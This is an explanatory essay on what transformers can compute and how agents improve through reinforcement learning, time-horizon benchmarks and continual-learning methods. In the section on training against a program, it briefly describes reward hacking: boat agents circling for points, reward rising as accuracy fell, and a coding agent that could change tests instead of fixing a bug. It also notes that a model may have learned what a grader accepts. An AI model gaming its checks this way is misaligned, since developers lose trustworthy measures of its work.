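So t(n) tokens are enough for anything that a Turing machine can do in t(n) steps, but not for anything that needs much more than t(n) + log n cells of memory. The proof of the first claim uses a transformer with small changes to the standard design, mainly in how the transformer rescales vectors between layers.

| Written tokens | With an input of 1,000 | What the transformer can solve |
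|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | 10 | At most, problems that need about log n cells of working memory |
| About n | 1,000 | Every task for a machine with a fixed number of states, including the cups |
| About n² | 1,000,000 | Whether one-way links connect two points |
| Any polynomial number | No fixed limit | Exactly the problems that a Turing machine solves in polynomial time |

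Extra layers can do the same job with far fewer sequential steps. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) studies transformers that repeat a block of layers about log n times, where n is the input length. Two swaps in a row amount to a single rearrangement, so a network can combine neighbouring pairs of swaps at the same time, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. Eight swaps take three rounds, a thousand take ten and a million take twenty. The paper proves that such a transformer can solve the cup and network-connection problems at any length. Widening the vectors is a poor substitute, because the width would have to grow faster than any polynomial in n.

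The same calculation shows what input sizes an ordinary transformer with a fixed number of layers can handle. With 32 layers, the construction covers fixed-state tasks on strings of up to 107 tokens and connections among up to 128 points. With 80 layers, it covers strings of up to 440,000 tokens and connections among up to 2.1 billion points. By these figures, each doubling of the string's length takes about four more layers. So the one-pass limit is real, but a deep model might reach it only on very long inputs. Merrill and Sabharwal also trained transformers on hard fixed-state tasks, and the depth required grew with the logarithm of the input length, as the theory predicts.

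Transformers can also gain this extra power without chain of thought. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that a looped transformer, which passes its internal state through the same layers repeatedly, can match any deterministic chain of thought in the same number of iterations. The proof doesn't show how well looped models reason after training.

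### A deployed model has a fixed window

Turing-completeness does not show that transformers have no architectural limit. Cui and colleagues object that most of the theorems describe a family of transformers rather than a single one that a company could deploy. If the context window or the numerical precision has to grow with the input, each input length needs a different model. They include Li and Wang's constant-size transformer in this group because its window grows. Li and Wang themselves note that longer inputs require new position signals so that attention can still find the oldest token in the window.

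In a deployed model, the context window and the precision are fixed, so a program around the model has to handle text that no longer fits. Cui and colleagues show that what the system can compute depends on how the program does this. If the program replaces old text with a summary of limited length, the system has a fixed amount of memory however long it runs, so it can't check whether two arbitrarily long strings are identical. If the program instead keeps the text in a queue, gives the model the front of the queue and adds each new token at the back, the system is as powerful as a Turing machine whose memory grows in proportion to the input, even if the model reads only two tokens at a time. If the system can also read and write an external memory, it is Turing-complete.

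The result about summaries doesn't contradict Brösamle and Eckstein, who let their summaries and models grow with the memory the computation needs. It matters for coding agents such as Codex, which compact long conversations. An agent that kept only a fixed-size summary would be a weak computer in this sense, but one that can also save and reopen files is not.

Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) also distinguish between a model and an agent in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*. They prove that a single fixed transformer with finite precision is not Turing-complete, even with chain of thought and unlimited input length. For example, in the sums 1 + 1, 1 + 1 + 1 and so on, every extra term changes the answer, but rounding means that at some length the network can no longer distinguish the sums. But a system that runs such a transformer in a loop, with a memory and a few simple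 tools for using that memory, is Turing-complete.

Qiao and colleagues also compared the two arrangements on 1,300 arithmetic expressions. The single model could reason in writing but had to solve the whole expression in one response. The agent chose one operation at a time, calculated it and put the result back into the stored expression. On expressions with 30 operations, the agent's accuracy was 23 percentage points higher for Llama 3.1 8B, 18 for Qwen3-8B and 35 for GLM-4.5-Air. On short expressions the agent sometimes did no better or worse than the single model, because each extra call was another chance to make a mistake. The experiment isolates the benefit of the loop because the tools did no arithmetic, although the models are modest by current standards and could have solved any of these expressions with a calculator.

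### The proofs choose the weights

Training still has to find weights like these, and *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) argues that greater expressive power can make them harder to find. If a learner considers every computable rule, some of those rules will always fit all the examples so far but get the next one wrong, so no fixed number of examples is enough without further assumptions.

Parity, the task of determining whether the number of 1s is odd or even, is an example of the gap. It is in TC⁰, so the one-pass limit doesn't rule it out. But when Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, trained small transformers to do it in a single pass, the networks couldn't fit even their training data. The researchers compared the predictions of seven theories on a range of tasks and found that predictions that a task would be hard were much more reliable than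 predictions that it would be easy. A prediction of "easy" is often based on a solution someone has built by hand, or merely on the fact that the theory doesn't exclude one.

Letting the model write out its steps does not remove this difficulty. Kraus and colleagues asked which written procedures a transformer could learn from short examples and then follow correctly on longer ones. With a fixed vocabulary and standard position encodings, they could expect this only for problems in TC⁰. Chain of thought greatly expands what a transformer can compute in theory, but most of that gain disappears if the model must be guaranteed to generalise to greater lengths. The full theorem of Jiang and colleagues avoids this limit by using a more general kind of position encoding.

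The difficulty is finding things in a long record. To simulate a tape, the transformer has to copy arbitrary strings and find a cell's most recent value among many older ones. Kraus and colleagues suggest giving each cell its own label, which they call a signpost token, and recording both the old and new values at every change, such as "from 0 to 1". The transformer can then recover the current value by counting changes. Kraus and colleagues prove that if the supply of labels grows with the problem, a transformer can learn to simulate any Turing machine and generalise to longer runs. Labels and change records also helped in experiments, for networks they trained from scratch and for existing models such as Llama 3.3 70B.

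A proof that training will eventually succeed may not show how much training is enough. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that no general procedure can calculate in advance how long the training examples have to be.

Training can still work very well when the written procedure suits the network. Brösamle and Eckstein trained small transformers to imitate a search algorithm on difficult Sudoku puzzles. A six-layer model learned the algorithm when it wrote regular summaries. Without summaries, a model of the same size did badly on long solutions after training on examples of up to 16,384 tokens. Adding two layers fixed the problem, while raising the precision from 16 to 32 bits made almost no difference.

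They then trained a 12-layer model with summaries on puzzles that took at most 4,096 tokens. It solved 92 of the 100 hardest test puzzles, which needed between one and nine million tokens each, so its solutions covered at least 92 million tokens without a fatal mistake. This is evidence against Yann LeCun's argument that small errors compound as a model writes, at least as a general law. But the model was following a fixed algorithm that it had learned from perfect examples. An agent repairing a booking program has no such algorithm to follow, and a Turing-completeness theorem doesn't show that the agent can avoid mistakes, because it assumes that every token is right.

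### Cost, and the company transformers keep

The theorems also don't show that a transformer would finish in a practical amount of time. Complexity theory counts a procedure that writes n² tokens as efficient. For an input of 1,000 tokens, it writes a million, which takes nearly three hours at 100 tokens per second. For an input of 10,000 tokens, it takes more than eleven days. Merrill and Sabharwal say that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of passes is probably impractical. The theorems are therefore compatible with Anil's complaint that chain of thought is an inefficient way around limited depth, because an architecture that did more within each pass could be faster without being able to compute anything new.

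Turing-completeness is also too common to favour one architecture over another. A short rule table with a queue is Turing-complete, and so are machines with a few counters and recurrent networks with exact arithmetic. As Cui and colleagues point out, any system that can run Python programs is Turing-complete regardless of the model inside it, and many of today's agents can do that.

Expressive power is still not the obstacle for an agent that can write intermediate steps and keep them in a large enough memory. This weakens an argument Dwarkesh Patel attributes to Richard Sutton, that learning on the job requires a new architecture. Learning algorithms are computations, so a transformer with frozen weights and an external memory could in principle carry out any of them, even one that trains a second neural network whose weights it keeps in its files. Doing so would be extremely slow, and nobody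 has shown that ordinary training would produce a model that does it well. These are serious objections, but they don't show that frozen weights make learning impossible.

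## How far has training alone carried transformer agents?

A proof of Turing-completeness assumes that every token is right, but real models make mistakes. In 2023 Yann LeCun turned this into an argument against language models, on a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model writes one token at a time and reads back what it has written. LeCun's argument assumes that each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, so all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. For any p below 1, pⁿ shrinks towards zero as n grows.

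The agent that repaired the booking program made fifty calls. If each call had a 99% chance of being right and one error ruined the job, the repair would succeed about 61% of the time. A job of five hundred calls would succeed less than 1% of the time. Setting pⁿ to one half gives the length at which success becomes a coin toss:

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

| Chance that a step succeeds | Steps at which overall success falls to 50% | Chance of completing 500 steps |
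|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | Practically zero |
| 0.99 | 69 | 0.7% |
| 0.999 | 693 | 61% |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 95% |

The table also provides part of a reply to LeCun. Cutting the error rate to a tenth lets a model complete a job ten times as long, although its score on a test of single steps would rise only from 99% to 99.9%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that the length of job a model can complete may therefore grow exponentially even while each new model improves less per step than the one before.

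The formula also treats every error as permanent, which is wrong for many agents. The booking agent broke two tests at call twenty, saw them fail and fixed what it had broken. Suppose an agent gets 99% of steps right and corrects nine in ten of its errors. Only one step in a thousand then leaves an uncorrected error, so the length of task it can finish half the time rises from 69 steps to 693, not counting the extra steps spent on repairs.

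### When one error leads to another

Real models could also do worse than the formula predicts if one mistake made the next more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned whole numbers from −99 to 99 to common five-letter words. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

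All but the two smallest of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested were nearly perfect on the first turn. But when the models had to answer without writing out their reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. If the error rate were constant, it would have to be about one turn in 22, far higher than the models' error rate at the start.

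To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns. With a fully correct record, models of over 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100. Their accuracy fell as the record contained more wrong totals, and making the models larger didn't help. The researchers call this self-conditioning. They suspect it comes from next-token training, since a likely continuation of an error-filled record is another error.

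Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not show self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. The training may have led them to favour getting the task right over continuing the pattern. But the system also removed their reasoning from earlier turns, which may have helped them start afresh, and deleting old turns reduced self-conditioning in the other models too. The experiment therefore shows that a transformer can avoid self-conditioning, but it doesn't prove that reinforcement learning was the reason.

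A second test measured the longest list of words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, failed at four words. DeepSeek-R1, which has the same architecture but further training to reason in writing, managed over 100. Among other 2025 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120 words, Grok 4 384, Claude-4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If GPT-5's errors were independent, its result would imply about one error in 10,000 additions.

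The jump from V3 to R1 is hard to explain by architecture, although it reflects both the training and the written steps. Qwen3-Next, a hybrid model, did beat larger models that used only standard attention, which favours a different design. Sinha and colleagues describe their results as observations about current models, not inherent properties of transformers. Their task, adding up words, is also much simpler than repairing software.

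### Training against a program

Developers get much of this improvement from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an ordinary program judges the model's answers, for example by running a unit test. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, distinguishes this from two other ways of training a model after pretraining. One has the model imitate good examples, which teaches form. The other rewards it for answers that a second, learned model scores highly, which teaches taste.

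Suppose a developer wants the booking agent to get better at repairs. The developer first builds an environment, or gym, containing a copy of a software project with a bug, the tools the agent may use, and tests that pass only when the bug is gone. The model then attempts the repair, say, eight times. Its attempts differ because the system picks tokens partly at random. After each attempt, the program runs the tests and gives a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise.

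The training algorithm now has to work out which attempts to encourage. A popular one is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath paper. It compares each attempt's reward, r, with the rewards of the whole group:

advantage = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of the eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each successful attempt then has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. The algorithm changes the weights to make the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failures less likely. It repeats this on many other tasks.

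This suits agents because their work often produces something a program can check, such as a passing test or a correctly completed form. Developers don't have to write out fifty good tool calls for the model to copy. If the agent succeeds more often when it reruns the tests after every change, training makes that habit more common, even if the developer never thought of it. Training can therefore raise p in LeCun's formula and also increase the share of errors that the agent repairs.

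Training can also stall. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. The model therefore has to succeed occasionally for this method to make it more reliable, unless the developer offers easier tasks or partial credit. Verma titles a chapter "RL Sharpens. It Does Not Expand", but Verma's experiments used one or a few processors, so they are weak evidence about what the largest companies can achieve.

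Another difficulty is that one reward covers a whole attempt. When a repair that took fifty calls fails, GRPO in this simple form discourages the call that found the faulty function as much as the one that broke two tests. The algorithm needs many attempts to average out such mistakes. Training can also be less stable with mixture-of-experts models.

The reward may also be a poor measure of what the developer wants. Verma describes a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 training steps while accuracy fell. Transformer describes an early OpenAI experiment in which agents controlling boats in a racing game drove in circles to collect points and never finished the race. A coding agent could similarly change the tests instead of fixing the bug, so the developer has to protect the checker as well as write it.

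### How long a task can agents complete?

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures agents by their 50% time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined this as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. To calibrate the scale, they timed people with relevant expertise on a collection of mostly software tasks. Because the horizon measures human time, an agent with a ten-hour horizon may finish a ten-hour task much sooner.

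In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour, and it had been doubling roughly every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase per year instead of roughly threefold. The models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimization tasks.

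The trend is more reliable than the number of hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) notes that most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which might also change the doubling time.

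These measurements also allow a rough check of the compounding argument on real software work. If an agent failed at a constant rate per hour of human work, the tasks it completed 80% of the time would be about a third as long as those it completed half the time, because ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) is 0.32. In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% success rate on tasks of 14.5 hours and an 80% success rate on tasks of about one hour, which is far less than a third as long. The comparison is approximate because METR reads both figures off a fitted curve. The agent failed more often on short tasks, and less often on long ones, than a constant failure rate would predict. Much of its trouble seems to have come from particular tasks it couldn't do, and less from accumulated errors.

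### Training or architecture?

Agents improved this much while nearly all leading models were transformers, but training may not explain all of the improvement. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the architectures of their leading models, so a company could have changed its version of the transformer without outsiders knowing.

Pretraining loss offers some indirect evidence. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate it using the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities the model assigns to the correct tokens in a text it hasn't seen. A lower loss means better prediction, and a loss of 0.91 corresponds to a typical probability of about 40% for the correct token.

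In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), emphasises that the loss doesn't include what reinforcement learning adds, because the tester measures it before that training begins. An architecture that helped a model predict text better would normally lower its loss. So if two models have the same loss but very different abilities, the most likely explanation is something that happened after pretraining.

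Several OpenAI models fit this description. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, lists their losses beside their scores on AECI, an index of general capability:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text, but o3 scored 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than GPT-4o, o3 and a second reasoning model, but scored below both reasoning models. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140, respectively.

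*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) extends the comparison from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The loss hardly changed, and Mowshowitz concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later training and the move to reasoning models. This is good but not conclusive evidence that training greatly improved the same kind of network. A design change that reduced the computation needed to process long texts could have helped agents without affecting the loss. Reasoning models also write much more before they answer, so part of their advantage comes from extra computation during use.

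*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits a trend to the losses of 13 OpenAI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. More computing power, better data and a better architecture could each lower the loss, and the measurements can't separate their effects, including for OpenAI's Astra models.

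gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposes an unexciting explanation, namely that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. gw offers this as the explanation to beat, not as an established fact. Some of the acceleration may not be real either. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Toby Ord suspects an artefact of measurement, and that OpenAI admits its test text is small, though Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the curve.

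OpenAI's chief scientist still thinks pretraining deserves most of the credit. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes the other techniques as mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from learning to predict data. On this view, reinforcement learning drew out abilities that GPT-4o already had in some form. That fits with GRPO, which needs the model to succeed occasionally in order to learn. But the harnessing helped a great deal, since o3 overtook a model with clearly better pretraining.

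A model may not improve as an agent at the same rate as it improves at prediction. In 2026, OpenAI's loss broke sharply with its earlier trend, but two indexes of general capability did not break with theirs. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises a note in which METR suggests, only as a hypothesis, that models differ in how well they use additional written tokens.

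Anthropic's evidence doesn't show how much of the progress came from training alone. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress, rather than greater computing power, has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years, but that term covers better architectures as well as better data and training methods. METR had access to Anthropic's internal figures on pretraining and reinforcement learning for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

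Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI systems doing research probably caused most of the acceleration. The blogger nostalgebraist disagrees in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running discussion thread. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in pace in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects both companies got the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning at different times. Neither explanation requires a new architecture, although AI systems that do research could be improving the architecture among other things.

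The case for training is therefore strong for the years up to late 2025 and much weaker for 2026. A company could strengthen it by training an old and a new architecture on the same data and environments and publishing both results, but this would also give its competitors useful information.

### Work that no program can check

The evaluations that show such rapid progress on software also include tasks that can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design AI evaluations that its researchers could use, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5's designs "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly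 below the bar" for models a year earlier.

OpenAI found a similar gap between its models' performance on tasks its employees had given them and on METR's original tasks, with the models doing worse on the employees' tasks. Faisal reports that the author and investor Ramez Naam used data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind to calculate time horizons for real work completed 80% of the time. Naam's estimates were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, while extrapolations from METR's chart were 41 and 33 times as long. The exact ratios deserve some caution because Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure and because everyday tasks differ from METR's in more than whether a program can check them.

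Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None met the group's standard for an employee, including the two that led its own capabilities index. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can easily check answers. The group warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work without such checks.

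This pattern suggests that agents are limited more by a shortage of good feedback than by the network's computing ability. If limited depth or memory were the main obstacle, it should also hold agents back on software tasks that take a person 27 hours. But open-ended work also depends more on experience of the workplace, a difference the transformer's critics would stress. An evaluation is useful to METR only if it suits METR's current research, and a new employee would learn what suits it over months of working there. The poor results could reflect a lack of training, a lack of workplace experience or both.

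Developers can extend reinforcement learning to more kinds of work, but each kind needs tasks, tools and a checker that the model can't easily fool. The booking program already has tests. It is harder to check whether customers would like a redesigned calendar, because finding out may take months and the result may depend on many other things the company did in that time. Jerry Tworek's complaint that the laboratory does the learning is strongest in cases like this.

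The need for separate environments would matter less if practice on checkable tasks also improved judgment elsewhere. Claude Opus 5.5's better evaluation designs hint that it might, but they could equally come from practice on similar tasks. Anthropic hasn't published enough about the model's training for outsiders to tell. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

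## What can a deployed transformer learn from its own experience?

Training in a laboratory can't teach an agent what it could learn only from a particular company. Suppose an agent spends Monday morning on a company's tests, which keep failing at random. It discovers that they pass reliably only if it runs them one at a time, because they all write to the same database. Nobody had written down this unusual setting. On Friday, the agent gets another task in the same codebase.

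A standard transformer can use Monday's discovery on Friday if that session is still in its context window, if the agent saved a note about the discovery, or if someone has since trained the weights on it. These methods differ in how much of the session they preserve and in the resources they require.

### Keeping Monday in the context window

The simplest way for a deployed transformer to learn from its experience is to keep the same session open indefinitely. The agent's failed runs, wrong guesses and eventual success all stay in the context, where the model can attend to them later. This is in-context learning, which OpenAI demonstrated with GPT-3 in 2020. The system stores only the text and its KV cache.

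In-context learning is fast, since one event can be enough, and it discards nothing while the text fits in the context. But it uses a lot of memory and computation to remember one setting. The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares a context of 128,000 tokens to a 300-page book. At the 144 KiB per token that Raschka calculated for Qwen3 8B, the cache for that book would take 17.6 GiB. With full attention, the model would have to read the whole cache for every new token, even if Friday's job had nothing to do with tests.

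Agents also fill their context windows quickly. According to the essay, METR allowed Claude Opus 4.5 up to 8 million tokens for a single task, 40 times what its window could hold. Some windows now hold one or two million tokens, but an agent that worked all week could still run out of room for its record of what it did on Monday.

One commenter on the essay thinks the bigger problem is the training data. Long training texts are mostly books, PDFs and snippets that developers have joined together. Few of them show someone failing, getting feedback and doing better next time. If the commenter is right, developers could make transformers much better at learning within a long context by changing the data, without changing the architecture.

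### Notes, retrieval and summaries

A note uses far fewer tokens. Before finishing on Monday, the agent could add "run the tests one at a time, because they share a database" to a file that the harness loads at the start of every session. On Friday, the note would take up fewer than 20 tokens. The agent would lose whatever it didn't write down, including how it traced the failures to the database.

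A company with thousands of notes can't load them all into the prompt, so the harness has to search them. In retrieval-augmented generation, the system searches a database for the documents most relevant to the current request and adds them to the prompt. But if Friday's request is to add a column to an exported calendar, it may look nothing like a note about tests, and the search could miss the note until the tests start failing again.

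Compaction has a similar weakness, because the model has to guess which details it will need later. Developers can train models to choose better. Context-Folding, for example, trains an agent to work on each subtask in a separate branch and keep only a short summary of the result. According to the essay, this makes the active context about ten times smaller.

Notes can also go out of date. If a colleague gives each test its own database on Wednesday, an agent that still follows its old note on Friday will run the tests slowly for no reason. An agent has to decide both what to store in memory and when to stop relying on it.

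### Do agents improve over a series of tasks?

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests this with series of problems whose shared structure an agent can discover only by working on them. In one series, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The column names are obscure, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. An agent that remembers these quirks needs fewer queries for later questions. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

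A strong model might do well on such a series without learning anything, so the researchers also ran each system with its memory wiped before every problem. They then calculated:

gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

If an agent scores 0.2 without memory and 0.4 with it, and the maximum is 1, its gain is 25%. Averaged over six kinds of work, the results included:

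| Memory | Model | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code, with automatic compaction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Notepad that the model maintains | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| Mem0, which retrieves ten stored memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Whole history in the context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
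| Codex, with automatic compaction | GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | $27.20 |
| ACE, a playbook updated after each problem | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Notepad that the model maintains | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the history works better than dedicated memory systems. Their results support this for the notepads and ACE, but Mem0 matched the plain history, and Claude Code's difference from it was within the margin of error. Each series also had only tens of problems, which suits a method that keeps everything, whereas the history from a year of work would no longer fit in the context window.

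Even the best system captured only about a quarter of the possible improvement. It learned quickly in sales forecasting and radio signal monitoring, but gained very little in poker, disease studies or adapting to a codebase. The codebase result is the most worrying for the agent in the Monday example. Agents often repeated early mistakes even when feedback contradicted them. The notepad with Sonnet was the best at carrying knowledge into changed conditions, but it was slower to take in new information.

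Written lessons did better in *ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which gave agents 100 related tasks in each of five fields, including law and finance. After each task, the agent received feedback and could write or revise "skills", documents with reusable instructions. In 14 of 15 combinations of model and field, agents performed better when they worked through the tasks in sequence than when they started afresh on each one.

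The researchers then compared the skill library with keeping earlier work and feedback in the context, using two models in three fields. Averaged across the six combinations, the agents scored 0.47 when they started afresh and 0.57 with either the history or the skill library. Skills helped more when a task needed a repeatable procedure or a precise output format, while the history was often better for open-ended work. GPT-4o, the weakest of the three models in the main test, wrote more skills than the others but reused them less often.

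Some of this improvement may be shallow. In healthcare, GPT-5.3-Codex's score on questions with one exact answer rose from 0.32 to 0.86, with or without a skill library. The model may have learned, in part, what kind of answer the grader accepted.

*Continual Learning Exam* comes closer to a real job. Each of its 120 tasks is a series of five assignments, and an agent must pass one to reach the next. In one series, an agent first works out which bug fixes affect a company's chips and eventually writes a notice to customers about chips already sold. The best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished 23.3% of the series, even with feedback and a second attempt.

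These low scores don't prove that the agents failed to learn, because the assignments are hard and one failure ends the series. The benchmark also doesn't test the agents with their memory erased between tasks. The software around a model, or harness, does affect the scores. With the same six models, Hermes-Agent passed an average of 28.2% of assignments and OpenClaw passed 16.8%, though the two harnesses may differ in more than memory.

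SWE-Bench-CL, a test closer to the Monday example, arranges software problems from the same repository in sequence, but Asawa and colleagues say its pass-or-fail scoring is saturated. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) extends the idea to machine-learning research and measures whether earlier projects change where an agent starts, what it tries and how well it does.

### Why new training erases old knowledge

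The remaining option is to train the weights on Monday's experience. The agent would then need no note and no space in its context, but it might lose other knowledge. Researchers reported in 1989 that training a network on new material could wipe out what it had learned before. They called this catastrophic interference, though it is now more commonly called catastrophic forgetting.

We can see why this happens in a network with two weights, a and b. For inputs x and y, it outputs ax + by. It has learned to output 1 for the input (1, 1), using a = 1 and b = 0. Now it has to learn to output 0 for (1, 0), for which it currently outputs 1.

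Training follows the gradient, which gives the direction to change each weight to reduce the error on the current data. Because y is 0 in the new example, b has no effect on the answer, and training changes only a, from 1 to 0. The network now gets the new example right, but it also outputs 0 for (1, 1), so it has forgotten the old one. The weights a = 0 and b = 1 would have got both right, but training didn't find them because the old example contributed nothing to the gradient.

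The usual remedy is replay, which means mixing old examples in with the new ones. Here, the old example would push b up while the new one pushed a down, until both answers were right. A large language model has billions of weights instead of two, but different pieces of knowledge still share them, and a gradient computed only from Monday's session would do nothing to preserve the model's knowledge of French or algebra.

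Replay takes more computation as experience accumulates, because the developer has more to rehearse. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) adds that modern models go through several rounds of training, so a developer would have to preserve the results of every round, including the facts from pretraining and the ability to follow instructions.

### Training fewer weights

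Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. It replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are much thinner matrices. If W has 2,048 rows and columns, it contains about 4.2 million weights. With a rank of 32, B and A together contain 131,072, or about 3% as many. Google already lets customers adapt Gemini models this way, according to Transformer.

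A company could keep a LoRA adapter for its own code and remove it to get the original model back. But while the adapter is in place, BA affects every input that passes through that matrix, including inputs unrelated to the company's tests, so the model can still forget in practice even though W hasn't changed. Lin and colleagues cite earlier research which found that LoRA forgets less than full training but also learns less.

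Lin's team, most of them at Meta, tried to confine each update to the weights that store the new fact. In a transformer with 1.3 billion parameters, they replaced one of the 22 feed-forward networks with a pool of a million memory slots. In each of four heads, a token reads only the 32 slots that match it best. The slots are ordinary trainable weights, so training can store a new fact by changing a few of them.

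Updating every slot that a new fact uses still caused forgetting, because some of those slots also help with grammar or general knowledge. The researchers therefore gave each slot a score:

score = share of current reads × log((N + 1)/(n + 1))

N is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary pretraining text, here 1,000, and n is the number of those batches that use the slot. If all 1,000 use it, the logarithm is 0, so training does not update the slot. If only nine do, the logarithm is about 4.6. Training updates the 500 slots with the highest scores and freezes the rest of the model.

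The researchers taught the model 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, and then tested it on a separate set of questions. Its score fell by 89% after full training and by 71% with LoRA, but by only 11% with the sparse method, which taught it at least as many of the new facts. In examples the researchers examined, changing as few as 25 slots was enough for the model to learn a fact.

Part of the difference came from the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, because the researchers used whichever one worked best for each method. The sparse method still forgot less when all three used the same optimiser. A more practical obstacle is that most models have no memory layers. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds them to models that have already been pretrained, and again reports fast learning with little forgetting. With full training, the model learned less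 and became much worse at solving school mathematics problems.

### Letting the model write its own lessons

Even if forgetting weren't a problem, somebody would have to turn Monday's session into training data. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system in which the model does this itself. The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", such as a list of things that follow from the passage. A program then trains a LoRA adapter on the self-edit and tests the updated model with questions about the passage, without showing it the text. The self-edits that lead to the best answers are used to train the model to write better ones.

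The researchers tested SEAL with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on passages from a reading-comprehension dataset. The table gives the percentage of questions that the model answered correctly after learning from one passage or from 200 together:

| What the model trained on | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| The passage and self-edits from the untrained system | 39.7 | 41.0 |
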